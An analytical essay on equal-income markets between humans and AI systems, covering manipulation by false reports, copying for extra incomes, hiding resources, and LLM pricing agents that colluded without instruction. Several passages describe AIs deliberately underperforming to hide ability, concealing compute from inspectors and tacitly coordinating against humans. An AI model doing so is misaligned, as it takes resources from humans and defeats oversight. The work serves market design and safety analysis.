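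The third participant is honest and ends up with less of both goods, even though it has one fewer rival. An equal share has grown from a third of everything to half, and the third participant still does at least as well as it would with an equal share. A participant's guaranteed minimum can therefore rise while its actual outcome gets worse.

This example works only if participants don't readily substitute one good for the other. With the spending shares of the two-good example, a bloc never gains by withdrawing members, because an extra income brings it more of both goods. But an organiser who doesn't know the participants' preferences can't assume that a bloc with fewer registered members is less dangerous.

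Thomson also examines markets in which participants trade goods they already own. One participant can give its goods to another and stay out of the market, and the pair may gain. A participant can also split its goods with a newcomer who hands everything back after trading. In his example of splitting, two participants each own 120 units of both goods. Without the split, the first ends up with 60 of A and 180 of B. If it gives half its goods to a newcomer who shares the other participant's tastes, the first participant and the newcomer together end up with 98 of A and 186 of B. The split adds no goods to the market, but the newcomer's purchases change the prices in the first participant's favour, much as a false report would have done.

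Thomson's splitter gains under linear prices, where twice the goods cost twice as much, because it is large enough to move those prices. *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (2020) notes that linear prices give buyers no incentive to split a purchase between identities, which is correct for a buyer too small to affect prices. The paper studies pricing rules that do create this incentive because the cost of a bundle rises faster than its size. If a bundle's cost is the square of its size, for example, a buyer that splits a purchase equally between two identities pays half as much. Neither case involves the more basic incentive in an equal-income market, where a new identity brings a new income.

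In Thomson's analysis, a participant acting alone never gains by privately giving another, before the market opens, the trade that the other would have made there. The second participant then stays out of the market. The first enters with goods worth as much as before at the old prices, so the same prices still clear the market and the outcome doesn't change. Thomson explains that two participants who make such a delivery together can arrange their remaining goods so that prices move, and may gain.

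### Should each copy count as a claimant?

The case for giving each copy an income is that if the original AI has a claim to one because its welfare counts, a copy with the same capacities has the same kind of claim. Having the same tastes as the original does not disqualify a copy, since two humans with identical tastes each get an income. Being created recently does not disqualify it either, at least if the compact also gives incomes to children born after it was signed. Copies that run separately will also acquire different memories and projects, and may in time disagree about how to use the goods.

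However, a rule that pays an income for each copy gives an AI an incentive to make copies. With one human and K copies, the human's guaranteed share is 1/(K + 1), which the AI can push as close to zero as its hardware allows. Human births dilute shares too, but they are slow, and parents don't control their children's incomes for life. Perrier's conditions allow remedies such as a price on copying. Nag calculates how much an identity must cost to deter Sybil attacks in large markets. Such a price deters fake claimants, but charging to register a copy that really has welfare is harder to justify.

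It is also unclear how to count copies. A single model can run as thousands of instances that last a few minutes each. It could start many of them the day before the market opens, collect their incomes, pool the goods and shut most of them down. Requiring instances to run for a year would reduce this abuse, but the AI could keep them running that long.

Copies that choose their reports together may still have separate interests, so their coordination doesn't show that they are one claimant who should get one income. Human families also pool their money and shop together, and nobody concludes that a family of four should have one person's share. The market reason for treating a bloc as a single participant is that, unlike a family, it is large enough to move prices. That is an argument for limiting the bloc's coordination, but it doesn't settle how much income its members deserve.

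Creditors dividing up a bankrupt firm face a simpler version of the problem. Thomson points to a literature on merging and splitting claims that goes back to O'Neill's work in 1982. If every creditor received the same amount, each would split its claim among friends. Paying in proportion to the size of the claim removes that incentive, because two half-sized claims pay the same in total as one full-sized claim. A creditor's claim has a size in dollars that doesn't depend on how many people hold it, but a claim to an equal share of the world's resources has no such size, so the organiser would have to decide how much each party is owed before applying the same remedy.

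A compact could make that decision once and let each AI divide its original income among any copies it makes. The AI would then have no reason to copy itself just to collect more income. In the two-good example, an honest AI with nine copies would leave the human with 0.606, while each copy got about 0.067. The copies might reasonably object that they are poor because of a decision they didn't make. The compact would still have to set the initial number of claimants. If it counts the AI as one claimant alongside eight billion humans, the AI has almost no market power or resources. If it counts humanity and the AI as one claimant each, copying can't dilute humanity's half, but the AI starts with half the money and can move prices from the start.

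## Withholding resources from the market

Even if an organiser could read an AI's preferences directly, so that false reports were impossible, the AI could still move prices in the second form of the market. In that form, each participant receives an equal share of the goods themselves and then trades, so the AI could bring only part of its share to the market and keep the rest for private use. If the AI sells land, withholding some of it makes land scarcer and raises the price of the land it does sell. The AI can't do this in the token form, because the organiser holds all the goods until the end.

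### Hiding land in the two-good example

The human and the AI each start with 0.5 of the compute and 0.5 of the land, and both are honest about their tastes. The AI hides an amount h of its land. Let r be the price of land in units of compute. The human's share is then worth 0.5 + 0.5r, and the human spends a fifth of that on compute. The AI's visible goods are worth 0.5 + (0.5 − h)r, and it spends four fifths of that on compute. Together they must buy exactly one unit of compute, which gives

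r = 0.5/(0.5 − 0.8h)

| Land the AI hides | Price of land in compute | AI's final compute and land | AI's utility | AI's utility if it destroys the land instead | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.800, 0.200 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| 0.1 | 1.19 | 0.781, 0.264 | 0.629 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
| 0.208 (best) | 1.50 | 0.750, 0.333 | 0.638 | 0.524 | 0.548 |
| 0.3 | 1.92 | 0.708, 0.392 | 0.629 | 0.471 | 0.525 |
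| 0.5 | 5.00 | 0.400, 0.520 | 0.422 | 0.220 | 0.502 |

An AI that hides about 0.208 of the land sells another 0.167 for 0.25 of the compute. It comes out of the market with 0.125 of the land, adds the hidden 0.208, and ends up with 0.333 of the land and 0.75 of the compute. It got exactly the same bundle from its best false report, because in both cases it picks the point on the human's offer curve that leaves it the best remainder.

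The AI could also reach this point by claiming to own 1.25 more units of compute than it does. The organiser would expect such a rich participant to keep more of its land, and the price of land would again rise to 1.5. The AI is buying compute, so nobody would ask it to deliver the units it doesn't have. Thomson's 1979 paper allows for such claims because traders need to prove ownership only when they conclude a deal. In an equal-income market, the organiser knows what it handed out, so the AI would have to say the extra compute came from elsewhere.

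### Why it matters where the hidden goods came from

The human keeps both guarantees when the AI hides part of its equal share. Trading at market prices doesn't change the value of what a participant holds, so the AI's final holdings, including the hidden land, are worth as much as an equal share. The human had the same amount to spend, and so could have bought the AI's bundle or kept an equal share. At a land price of 1.5, each side's holdings are worth 1.25 units of compute.

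This argument fails when an agent has goods from outside the division. Suppose the AI controls a second unit of compute and a second unit of land that the organiser doesn't know about. Even if it takes prices as given, it trades its whole share of land for compute, and the human gets a utility of 0.70, as in the earlier case of an AI with land elsewhere. An equal share of everything would be worth 1 to the human, and the AI's total holdings would be worth 1.13 to the human, who would therefore envy the AI if they knew about the hidden goods. If the AI had declared everything and traded honestly, the human would have had a utility of 1.21.

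In this example the false inventory costs the human far more than any manipulation of prices did.

### Postlewaite's theorem and its extensions

Thomson credits Leonid Hurwicz and Andrew Postlewaite with distinguishing two ways participants can manipulate a market through their endowments, which are what they own before trade. Farmers who burn crops to raise the price are destroying resources, so the economy has less afterwards. An oil company that understates its reserves is withholding resources, and it can use or sell the oil later.

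Postlewaite showed in 1979 that if a rule always produces an efficient outcome and never leaves a participant worse off than with its own endowment, then in some circumstances a participant can gain by hiding part of its endowment and consuming it afterwards. Thomson extended this in 1987 to participants who recover only part of what they hide. Yi (1991), in *Manipulation via Withholding*, proved both results without assuming that the rule leaves nobody worse off. An organiser therefore can't escape the problem by replacing the market with another efficient rule.

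Hidden resources are often awkward to use, so an AI may recover only part of their benefit. In the two-good example, the AI gains from hiding a little land only if it can later get the benefit of more than 52% of it. An organiser could deter this AI by making hidden land about half as useful as declared land, without having to find every hidden plot. The threshold depends on tastes, and for some tastes the AI gains from removing goods from the market even if it loses them completely.

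### Both sides hiding, and Safra's large markets

The human sells compute and can hide some of it from the market. In one equilibrium of the two-good example, each side hides about 0.21 of the good it sells. Compute and land have the same price, as they do when both sides are honest, but each side sells only 0.13 instead of 0.3 and gets a utility of 0.567. They lose more than a third of their gains from trade, compared with about a quarter when they misreport spending shares.

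Neither side can end up below its equal share in an equilibrium because, as Thomson notes, each side can always declare its true endowment. Thomson also shows that, depending on the participants' preferences, equilibria can be close to the honest outcome, to one side's monopoly outcome or to no trade. If both sides have linear utilities and value the goods at different rates, the only possible equilibrium is no trade.

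Safra asked whether this improves as the market grows. In his model, participants can hide goods and consume them later, and can also exaggerate a little. He keeps the number of types of participant fixed while the number of participants rises, and assumes that market-clearing prices respond smoothly to small changes. Suppose one participant varies its declaration while the others keep theirs the same. In a small market, the bundles it can obtain form a curve, because each extra unit it sells lowers the price of every unit it sells. As the market grows, the curve straightens towards the budget line of a price-taker. Since indifference curves are strictly curved, the best point on a nearly straight curve is unique and lies close to the bundle a price-taker would choose. Safra then shows that there are declarations that put every participant at its best point simultaneously, and that these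 declarations approach the truth as the market grows.

With ten humans and ten AIs in the two-good example, each participant hides only about 0.013 of the good it sells, and together they recover almost all the gains from trade.

Safra also proves a partial converse. If a sequence of equilibria converges as the market grows, and prices respond smoothly at the limit, then the limit is a competitive outcome. No such guarantee holds when participants misreport their preferences, since Thomson's bad equilibria persisted however many copies of each participant he added. Those equilibria needed elaborate demand curves that grew increasingly sensitive to prices, whereas a declared endowment is just a list of quantities.

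Safra assumes that every participant declares some goods. This rules out a bad equilibrium in which everyone hides all their goods because, with nobody to trade with, no participant gains by declaring any. His result also requires each participant to become small relative to the market, so it doesn't cover a coordinated bloc that keeps a fixed share of the goods.

### Gaining by destroying goods or giving them away

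Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg published an example in 1974 in which a trader gains by throwing away some of its goods. One trader owns 20 units of a good x and another owns 10 units of a good y. Both have the same tastes and need some of each good. If the first trader brings all of its x to market, x is so plentiful that one unit of y trades for 8 units of x, and the trader ends up with 4 units of x and 2 of y. If it throws away half of its x before the market opens, one unit of y trades for one unit of x. Its 10 remaining units then buy far more than the original 20 did, and it ends up with 5 units of each good.

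As the table shows, the AI never gains by destroying its own resources in the two-good example, because both it and the human can switch fairly easily between compute and land. It does gain in the earlier example, where the AI needs two units of compute for every unit of land and the human needs the reverse. If both trade honestly from equal shares, the AI gets 0.667 units of compute and 0.333 units of land. If the AI destroys 0.1 of its 0.5 units of land before trading, the price of land rises from 1 to 7 units of compute. The AI then ends up with more of both goods, 0.733 units of compute and 0.367 units of land, and the human gets a fifth less of both.

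As the amount destroyed approaches 0.125, the AI's gain approaches 12.5% and the human's utility falls towards the value of an equal share. These are the same utilities as under the AI's best false report in that example, but here the AI doesn't lie or hide anything. An organiser who knew everyone's preferences, had a complete inventory and saw the land being destroyed would still find genuine market-clearing prices for what was left.

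A participant can also gain by giving some of its endowment to another participant who isn't hurt by the transfer. David Gale found this in 1974, and Thomson's 2012 paper mentions it as related earlier work. If the original outcome was efficient, some third participant has to lose. In a compact with several human groups, an AI could therefore give goods to one group and, through the effect on prices, gain at another group's expense.

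### When market power hurts its owner

Aumann found in 1973 that a monopoly can be a disadvantage. In the survey *Losses Due to Merger* (1980), Cave credits him with the first examples in which traders merge into one large trader and do worse in the core. Cave also reports that Okuno and colleagues found a similar effect when traders choose their strategies separately. Drèze, Gabszewicz and Postlewaite combined this section's two subjects in a 1977 paper, *Disadvantageous monopolies and disadvantageous endowments*.

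In the simplest of Cave's own examples, three people can share $1 if all of them agree, and get nothing otherwise. John Nash's standard bargaining solution gives each a third. If two of them merge into one party, each party gets half, so the merged two get 25 cents each instead of 33. They get less because each person's share came from the power to block the deal, and merging leaves the two with one veto between them. By the same arithmetic, nine AIs that bargain with one human over a fixed sum get nine tenths of it as separate parties and half as a bloc.

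In another of Cave's examples, a merged pair does worse because it can't resist temptation. Acting separately, two players get $2 each and a third gets $1. Acting together, the two could take $6 if the third player kept cooperating. The third player foresees this and changes its move to protect itself, so the pair gets nothing. Cave concludes that greater power led to greater greed. The pair would be better off if it could commit to behaving as two separate players.

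*Advantageous monopolies* (1977) studies the core of markets with one large trader, the monopolist, and one type of small trader. If identical small traders are treated equally, or all have the same homogeneous preferences, the monopolist always does at least as well as in some competitive outcome.

In an equal-income market between a human and an AI, the AI's market power probably won't backfire in this way. If the human trades truthfully whatever the AI does, the AI can always bring its whole share to market and get the honest outcome, so being able to withhold never has to leave it worse off. Market power hurts its holder only when others respond to it, for example by refusing a deal or hiding goods of their own.

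### What an AI could keep back

Thomson's 1979 paper sorts endowments by how easily an outsider can check them. Some, like the size of a plot of land, are easy to measure. Others require an audit that would be too costly to carry out on everyone. An outsider can observe abilities only indirectly and unreliably. Some of an AI's resources are easier to check than others.

Inspectors can only partly measure how much compute an AI has available. If they know where the data centres are, they can count the chips and measure the electricity they use. They can't work out from these figures how much useful work the chips can do, because better software gets more out of the same hardware, and an AI could keep an improvement to itself. Withholding compute can also amount to destroying it, because computing time can't be stored. An AI that holds it back must either use it privately or let it go to waste.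 Inspectors would therefore have to check what the chips were doing as well as how many there were.

Meters record energy drawn from a shared grid, so secret use is relatively hard. A private generator is easier to conceal, and a plant that shuts down, supposedly for maintenance, looks much the same whether it needs repairs or its owner wants to raise the price.

The AI's own services are probably the hardest resource to check. An AI that deliberately works below its ability looks like a less able one, and a test can establish only a lower bound on its ability. Thomson mentions the 24 hours in a day as a natural limit on what any participant can claim to have, but that limit is of little use for an AI that can run many copies of itself.

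Services also fall outside the equal share unless the compact explicitly includes them. The organiser hands out land and chips, but the AI already has its abilities when it arrives. If it withholds them, the human can't rely on the argument that the AI's final holdings cost no more than an equal share.

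## Evidence from course allocation, pricing software and AI agents

Nobody has yet run an equal-income market between humans and an independent AI. Business schools assign course seats through a similar market, and researchers have used their data to test such a market against a computer program that searches for profitable misreports. However, each student in those markets has only a tiny share of the money. Experiments with pricing software involve much larger players and test whether AIs can coordinate without being told to, but the software earns profits instead of spending an equal budget. Research on AI assistants that bargain for people offers evidence on what happens when one side is more skilled.

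### How business schools use nearly equal incomes

Course seats are indivisible, so an equal-income market may have no market-clearing prices. Suppose two students with 1 token each both want the last seat. If it costs 1 token or less, both can afford it, and if it costs more, neither can. But if one student has 1.02 tokens and the other has 1.01, any price between the two budgets clears the market. *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2011) bases an allocation rule on this idea, with incomes that are unequal but arbitrarily close together.

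Each student reports preferences over whole schedules, and a computer draws each student's budget at random from a narrow range. It then searches for course prices and gives every student the best schedule they can afford. A student may envy someone with a slightly larger budget, but removing one course from that person's schedule would always end the envy. The prices may also leave some courses slightly over or under capacity. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) calculates that, with 300 courses and at most eight per student, every course could miss its capacity by two seats in the worst case. This limit doesn't grow with the number of students, so it matters less in a large school.

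The Wharton School, which has about 1,700 students and offers up to 350 courses a semester, replaced an auction with a version of this rule called Course Match. Course Match first finds approximate prices and then raises them until no course is too full. It then gives students extra tokens, one student at a time, to buy leftover seats. Surveys before and after the change found large gains in satisfaction and perceived fairness.

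Student satisfaction is weak evidence that nobody gamed the system, and outsiders can't easily check whether anyone did. *Course Match* gives summary statistics for two semesters. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) notes that the software is a commercial product, and mentions no public implementation or large-scale data for evaluating it.

Budish, Cachon and colleagues call the underlying rule strategyproof because one student in a large market can't affect prices. A Wharton student has about 0.06% of the money, so the argument is plausible for ordinary price effects. But course seats are indivisible, so a tiny change in the reports can decide who gets the last seat.

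### A search for profitable misreports

To find out whether a student can gain by misreporting, researchers have to rerun the market for every misreport the student might try. This was impractical for years because a single run took a fleet of cloud servers about a day. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that solves even the paper's largest problems in under an hour on a laptop. The algorithm adjusts prices and also raises or lowers students' budgets by up to 0.01 tokens to match demand to the number of seats. These budget changes depend on what students report, so a student might get a favourable one by misreporting.

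A second program then simulates a strategic student. It starts from the student's actual report, raises or lowers the weight on one course at a time and reruns the market. It keeps the change that helps most and repeats until no change helps. Each trial uses only five random draws, so some apparent gains are due to luck. The researchers reran the promising misreports up to 200 times and kept only those with statistically significant gains.

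They tested the algorithm with unrestricted nudges and with two rules that limit them. Under the basic rule, no student may envy another who drew a smaller budget. They based the stricter rule on what their search for misreports found. For comparison, they also searched for misreports in the Harvard Business School draft, where students take turns picking one course at a time. Earlier research had shown that students can manipulate this draft.

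The table shows for how many students the search found a profitable misreport, and their average utility gain. The simulated student knows the classmates' preferences but not the random draws.

| School | Unrestricted nudges | Basic envy rule | Stricter envy rule | Harvard draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small business school, about 150 students | 1 (0.04%) | 0 | 1 (0.04%) | 66 (8.0%) |
| Ivy League business school, about 500 students | 21 (13.5%) | 15 (8.5%) | 1 (0.02%) | 107 (23.5%) |
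| Another business school, about 500 students | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 (26.3%) |

At the Ivy League school, about 4% of students could gain when nudges were unrestricted. Detailed knowledge of classmates helped, but even when the simulated student knew only the general mix of preferences, the search found 20 students who could gain, by 7.4% on average.

These misreports worked against early versions of the new algorithm. The algorithm schools had been using was too slow to test this way, but Budish, Gao and colleagues conjecture that students could manipulate the original rule too, since asking for a cheap course slightly raises its price and can leave a rival unable to afford a more popular one.

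### The misreport that nobody predicted

One of the paper's examples shows how a student with so little money can gain so much. Alice and Bob both want the last seat in a popular computer science course. Alice wants to do independent research even more, and that is free and open to everyone. Bob's second choice is a cheap economics course that is already full. If Alice gets the computer science seat, Bob buys the economics course and overfills it. The algorithm avoids this by setting Alice's budget slightly below Bob's, so he gets the computer science seat and she gets only her research.

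The basic envy rule allows this because Alice prefers her research to Bob's course. But suppose she claims to prefer computer science to research. According to her report, she would envy Bob, so when she draws the larger budget, the algorithm can't move it below his. This raises her chance of getting the seat, and she still gets her research however low she ranks it, because it is free.

The stricter rule compares Alice's courses with Bob's courses plus any free courses she likes. She would prefer the second set, so the rule protects her even if she reports her preferences truthfully. Under this rule, the search found almost no profitable misreports at any of the three schools.

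The misreport is simple in hindsight, but the researchers say they failed to predict it in over a year of work on the project. This is probably their most relevant finding for markets that include an AI, because a tireless optimiser may find loopholes that a market's designers don't know about, even when it has a fraction of a percent of the money and the market satisfies the theorems about large numbers of participants. Budish and colleagues explain that those theorems guarantee little here, because the number of students would have to be much larger than the number of possible ways to rank schedules. A student choosing five courses out of 50 already has more than two million schedules to rank.

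The same search helps whoever runs it first, and an organiser can run it before the market opens. But when an algorithm is fast, manipulating it also takes little computing. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) tests a different kind of rule, which matches participants to goods by their features. A random search over 200,000 false reports found one that raised a participant's true gain from about −10 to 24. The rule takes 7.6 microseconds to run in this case, so trying all 200,000 would take about a second and a half of computing time. The search held the other participants' reports fixed, so a real participant would have to know or guess them.

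### How far the course data reach

Budish and colleagues treat the preferences that students reported as their true ones, although some students may already have misreported theirs. Their search changes the weights on courses one at a time, so it could miss more complicated schemes, and it does not cover groups of students who misreport together. The manipulations were concentrated at one school, where two courses were so popular that their prices exceeded some students' budgets. Two of the five researchers are founding directors of Cognomos, the company that sells the system and supplied the data.

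Smaller markets may be easier to manipulate. Budish and colleagues mention a 2015 study by Wright and Vorobeychik, who adapted the rule to forming teams and tested it on 17 students ranking one another. The adapted rule was significantly easier to manipulate than an adapted version of the Harvard draft, the opposite of the result for courses. Choosing teammates also differs from choosing courses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of market size.

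The stricter envy rule wouldn't help the human in the two-good example. It limits how an algorithm may nudge budgets, but the human and the AI both have budgets of exactly 1. The AI gains because its report changes the prices.

Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025), in *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, look for a stronger guarantee for course allocation. They object that strategyproofness in the large doesn't ensure that telling the truth is always best for even a fraction of the participants in any finite market. Their alternative rounds the mix of reported preferences to a point on a random grid and computes prices from that point. One student's report rarely changes the selected point, so in a large market it is very likely that every student does best by telling the truth. A coarser grid makes honesty safer but fits the students' actual preferences less well.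 The protection also depends on each participant being small, since one with half the money could shift the mix of preferences much more than a single student can.

### Pricing software that avoids price wars

Course data can't show whether several AIs would coordinate their reports without an explicit agreement. The best-known experiments on this question concern sellers. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that programs using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, can settle on prices above the competitive level without being told to. The programs punished a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices, then eased the punishment over several periods. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, point out that such programs need long, costly training and are easy for competitors to exploit, which casts doubt on whether firms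 would use them.

Language models don't need this training. In the main experiment by Fish and colleagues, two agents built on GPT-4 each set the price for one of two competing firms over 300 periods. After every period, each agent received both prices and its own sales and profit. It could leave notes for its next turn but couldn't send messages to the other agent, and it wasn't told that its rival was a computer. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting that it cooperate or punish price cuts.

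Under the experiment's demand formula, with a unit cost of 1, the competitive price is about 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge a monopoly price of about 1.92. Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises the firms' combined profit by about half and cuts consumers' surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, by more than half. The firms gain only about three fifths of what consumers lose, and the rest goes to nobody.

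Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that the agent should avoid actions that undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more of the product. Prices over the last 50 periods were above the competitive level with both, but the set that stressed profitability led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. When the researchers asked, agents with those instructions also answered correctly that lower prices sell more. A firm's instructions could therefore lead to collusive prices without the firm intending it, and a regulator reading them might see nothing wrong.

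To find out why the agents kept prices high, the researchers examined their notes. Out of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers went back to early periods of the completed runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set a substantially higher price than it had with its original notes. Worries about price wars can thus raise prices, but the agents mentioned price wars so rarely that other causes probably matter too. The pricing data also fit a pattern of rewards and punishments, in which an agent follows its rival's price up or down for several periods.

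The main runs date from December 2023 and January 2024, so they used old models. In the 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, with random noise in the market, and when the two firms use different kinds of pricing agent. This makes it less likely that the result was a quirk of one early model. However, the markets are still simulations with a fixed demand formula, and the difference in results between the two sets of instructions shows how much wording can matter.

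Skill may make sellers less willing to cut prices. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study of human managers by Han, Huffman and Liu. Managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with lower skills favoured undercutting and overestimated how much it would earn. This is only a correlation among humans, but it gives some reason to doubt that smarter AIs would automatically compete harder.

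There is less evidence from real firms. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Fish and colleagues also cite research finding that markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. The faster growth could come from collusion, better knowledge of customers, or differences between firms that adopt AI and those that don't.

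### Dividing up markets

AIs can also coordinate by dividing a market among themselves. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports this behavior in language-model agents that chose how much of several goods to produce, with prices falling as total output rose.

A simple case shows why dividing markets is profitable. Suppose two firms can each produce the same two goods at no cost, and the price of each good is 1 minus the total amount of it on sale. If both firms compete in both markets, each good sells for 1/3 and each firm earns 2/9. If each firm sells only one good and leaves the other to its rival, both goods sell for 1/2 and each firm earns 1/4. Profits rise by an eighth and prices rise by 50%. Neither firm has to name a price or send a message, as long as each expects the other to stay in its own market.

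Choosing quantities resembles withholding resources more closely than choosing prices does. If two AIs sold land and compute to humans in a market where participants bring their own goods, each AI might learn to sell only one of those goods. But *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* doesn't involve equal incomes, and its firms keep the money they earn.

### From profits to equal budgets

Bidders who collude in an ordinary auction can pay less and keep the money they save. Fish and colleagues found that language models also collude in such auctions. But in an equal-income market, leftover tokens are worthless, so a group can gain only by making the goods it wants cheaper relative to the others. If all the AIs and humans in the two-good example had the same tastes, no agreement among the AIs could raise their total utility while the humans reported honestly.

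When tastes differ, AIs can benefit from a tacit agreement, and whether it lasts depends on how often the market runs. In the earlier case of two truthful humans and two AIs, each AI gets 2.1% more utility if both report 0.6 than if they act separately. In a market that runs only once, an AI can gain a further 2.7% by breaking the agreement and reporting about 0.725.

If the market runs repeatedly, an AI that switches may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. If one switch ends the agreement for good, the AI that switches gains 0.0087 in utility once and loses 0.0066 in every later round. It does better by keeping the agreement if it values each round more than about 57% as much as the one before. The switch would also raise the price of compute by nearly 8%, so the other AI could easily detect it.

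The pricing experiments are therefore weak evidence about a one-time division of the world's land, but they are much more relevant to an equal-income market that allocates computing power every hour. Agents there would see prices repeatedly and could learn to expect punishment, as the agents in the experiments appear to have done. The humans would then face the losses that a coordinated bloc would cause, even if no AI had agreed to join one.

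### Agents that buy and negotiate for people

Language-model agents already search for, negotiate over and pay for products. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, observes that these agents have common protocols for using tools, making payments and proving their identity, but none for allocating scarce resources. Research on agents that trade for people can therefore show how differences in skill affect a deal, but it doesn't test an equal-income market.

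Tomašev and colleagues cite what they describe as preliminary evidence from a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, in which more capable AI assistants tended to negotiate better deals for their users. They add that assistants could negotiate far more often than humans do, so a small advantage in each deal could add up to a large one.

The comparison with a compact is imperfect because a negotiator's main protection is being able to walk away, and they may accept a bad deal if it is slightly better than no deal. In an equal-income market, a truthful human always does at least as well as with an equal share, however skilled the AI is, and skill determines how any gains beyond that are divided.

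Older research suggests that traders' skill matters less than the rules of the market. Aldridge describes laboratory work by Vernon Smith, who found in 1962 that markets in which buyers and sellers call out offers become almost fully efficient very quickly, even with few traders. In 1993, Gode and Sunder replaced the humans with programs that made random offers but could never trade at a loss, and efficiency stayed close to the human level. Aldridge concludes that market structure accounts for most of the efficiency.

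However, a market can be highly efficient and still cause the harm that matters in a compact. When the AI in the two-good example submits its best false report, an efficient division could give both sides the same utilities with about 98% of the goods. An experimenter who measured only efficiency would conclude that the market worked very well, even though the human lost more than half of their gains from trade.

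### A large share of the budget

No participant in these studies holds a large share of the money in an equal-income market. In the course data searched for misreports, students at the small business school had the largest shares, at less than 1% each. The pricing agents were large enough to move prices, but they had no fixed budgets and their customers had no guarantee of an equal share. It is still unknown whether an AI with half the budget would misreport as theory predicts, and how much a real human would lose.

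Researchers could test this cheaply with the two-good example. They could give a language model half the tokens, tell it to maximise its own utility, and show it what a truthful human bought at several past prices. A truthful model would report 0.8 and a perfectly strategic one 0.6. Using nine AIs and nine humans instead of one of each would also test for coordination, because AIs acting separately should report about 0.79, while AIs that had learned to act together should report 0.6. Researchers would need to run the market both once and repeatedly with the same participants. They would also need to test both different models and copies of one model, because copies might reach the same report without learning from each other.

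## Rules that limit influence over prices, and what they cost

A large participant can gain by misreporting, hiding goods or coordinating because it can move prices. Ideally, an organiser would replace the market with a rule that is just as efficient and fair but under which everyone does best by being honest. Several theorems show that no such rule exists in small economies, so every remedy sacrifices some efficiency, fairness or incentive to be honest.

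### Why no rule keeps everything

Hurwicz (1972) proved that, for two participants with ordinary convex preferences, no strategyproof rule can guarantee both that the outcome is efficient and that neither participant ends up worse off than they started. *On the manipulability of efficient exchange rules* (Tierney, 2019) describes later work that dropped the requirement that nobody end up worse off. This work showed that, with two participants, every rule that is both strategyproof and efficient is dictatorial, meaning that one participant gets everything.

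The dictatorship result holds even for some simple preferences. Schummer (1996), in *Strategy-proofness versus efficiency on restricted domains*, proved it for two participants with homothetic, strictly convex preferences and for two participants with linear preferences. Hashimoto (2008) proved it for Cobb-Douglas preferences, the kind in the two-good example.

Cho and Thomson (2023), in *Strategy-proofness in private good economies with linear preferences*, consider any number of participants with linear preferences dividing a common stock. They prove that no efficient and strategyproof rule meets even the very weak fairness condition that participants with identical preferences end up equally well off. Tierney cites a related 2003 result by Serizawa and Weymark that, whatever minimum level of welfare one wants to guarantee, an efficient and strategyproof rule will sometimes leave somebody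 below it.

The two-good example shows where the conflict comes from. When the human's report is fixed, the AI in effect chooses from a menu of bundles by choosing what to report. Honesty is always its best choice only if an honest report gets it its favourite bundle on the menu. At that bundle, the AI is indifferent to a tiny step along the menu. Efficiency requires that the human be willing to trade compute for land at the same rate as the AI, so the human is indifferent to that step too. The human's utility is therefore the same everywhere on the menu, whatever the AI reports.

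Suppose the AI shares the human's tastes. Equal treatment and efficiency then give each side an equal share, worth 0.5. Since the human's utility doesn't depend on the AI's report, the human must get 0.5 whatever the AI's tastes are. By the same argument, the AI must get 0.5 whatever the human's tastes are. But with their actual tastes, both could have 0.606, so the rule isn't efficient.

Tierney studies how often people can gain by lying under an efficient and voluntary rule, in a model with one good and money. Somebody can gain by lying in nearly every economy (in a technical, topological sense) where the market would leave everyone with some money. Tierney adds that people don't manipulate at every chance, because it takes information and planning. A 2005 study by Keloharju and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that bidders for Finnish government bonds were exploiting their market power,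 although the auction format made it easy to do so. That is reassuring about bond dealers, but an AI with good data on human demand would find manipulation much easier.

### Dividing everything equally

The simplest strategyproof rule ignores the reports and gives each participant an equal share, worth 0.5 to each side in the two-good example.

Equal division stops the manipulation by preventing trade, which leaves both sides worse off than they would be in the ordinary market with the AI submitting its best false report. The human would still get 0.548 in that case.

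Equal division has two advantages. Because it uses no reports, it would have given the human who underestimated their need for compute 0.5, compared with 0.436 in the market. It is also the easiest rule to enforce against a more capable party, because inspectors only have to check that each side received half the land and half the chips.

After an equal division, the two sides would still want to trade, and banning trade would be hard because both gain from it. If the AI could make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, it could raise its own utility to about 0.70 and leave the human at 0.5. Equal division followed by unregulated bargaining could therefore be worse for the human than a market that the AI manipulates.

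### Discarding goods to make honesty pay

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, use the reports but remove the reward for lying. Their partial allocation rule computes the equal-income market outcome, then gives each participant only a fraction of its market bundle and discards the rest. The fraction depends on how much that participant's presence lowers the others' utilities. The organiser calculates it by dividing the product of the others' utilities in the market by what that product would be if the participant were absent.

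In a market with only one human and one AI, removing the AI would give the human all the goods and a utility of 1. With the AI present, the human's market utility is 0.606, so the AI keeps 60.6% of its own bundle. The AI's final utility is 0.606 × 0.606, or about 0.368, and the human's is the same.

The rule is strategyproof because the AI's final utility is now the product of both sides' market utilities, and the organiser already chooses the allocation with the highest product when the AI reports honestly. If the AI reported 0.6 instead of 0.8, its market bundle would be worth 0.638, but the human's would fall to 0.548, and the product would be only 0.350.

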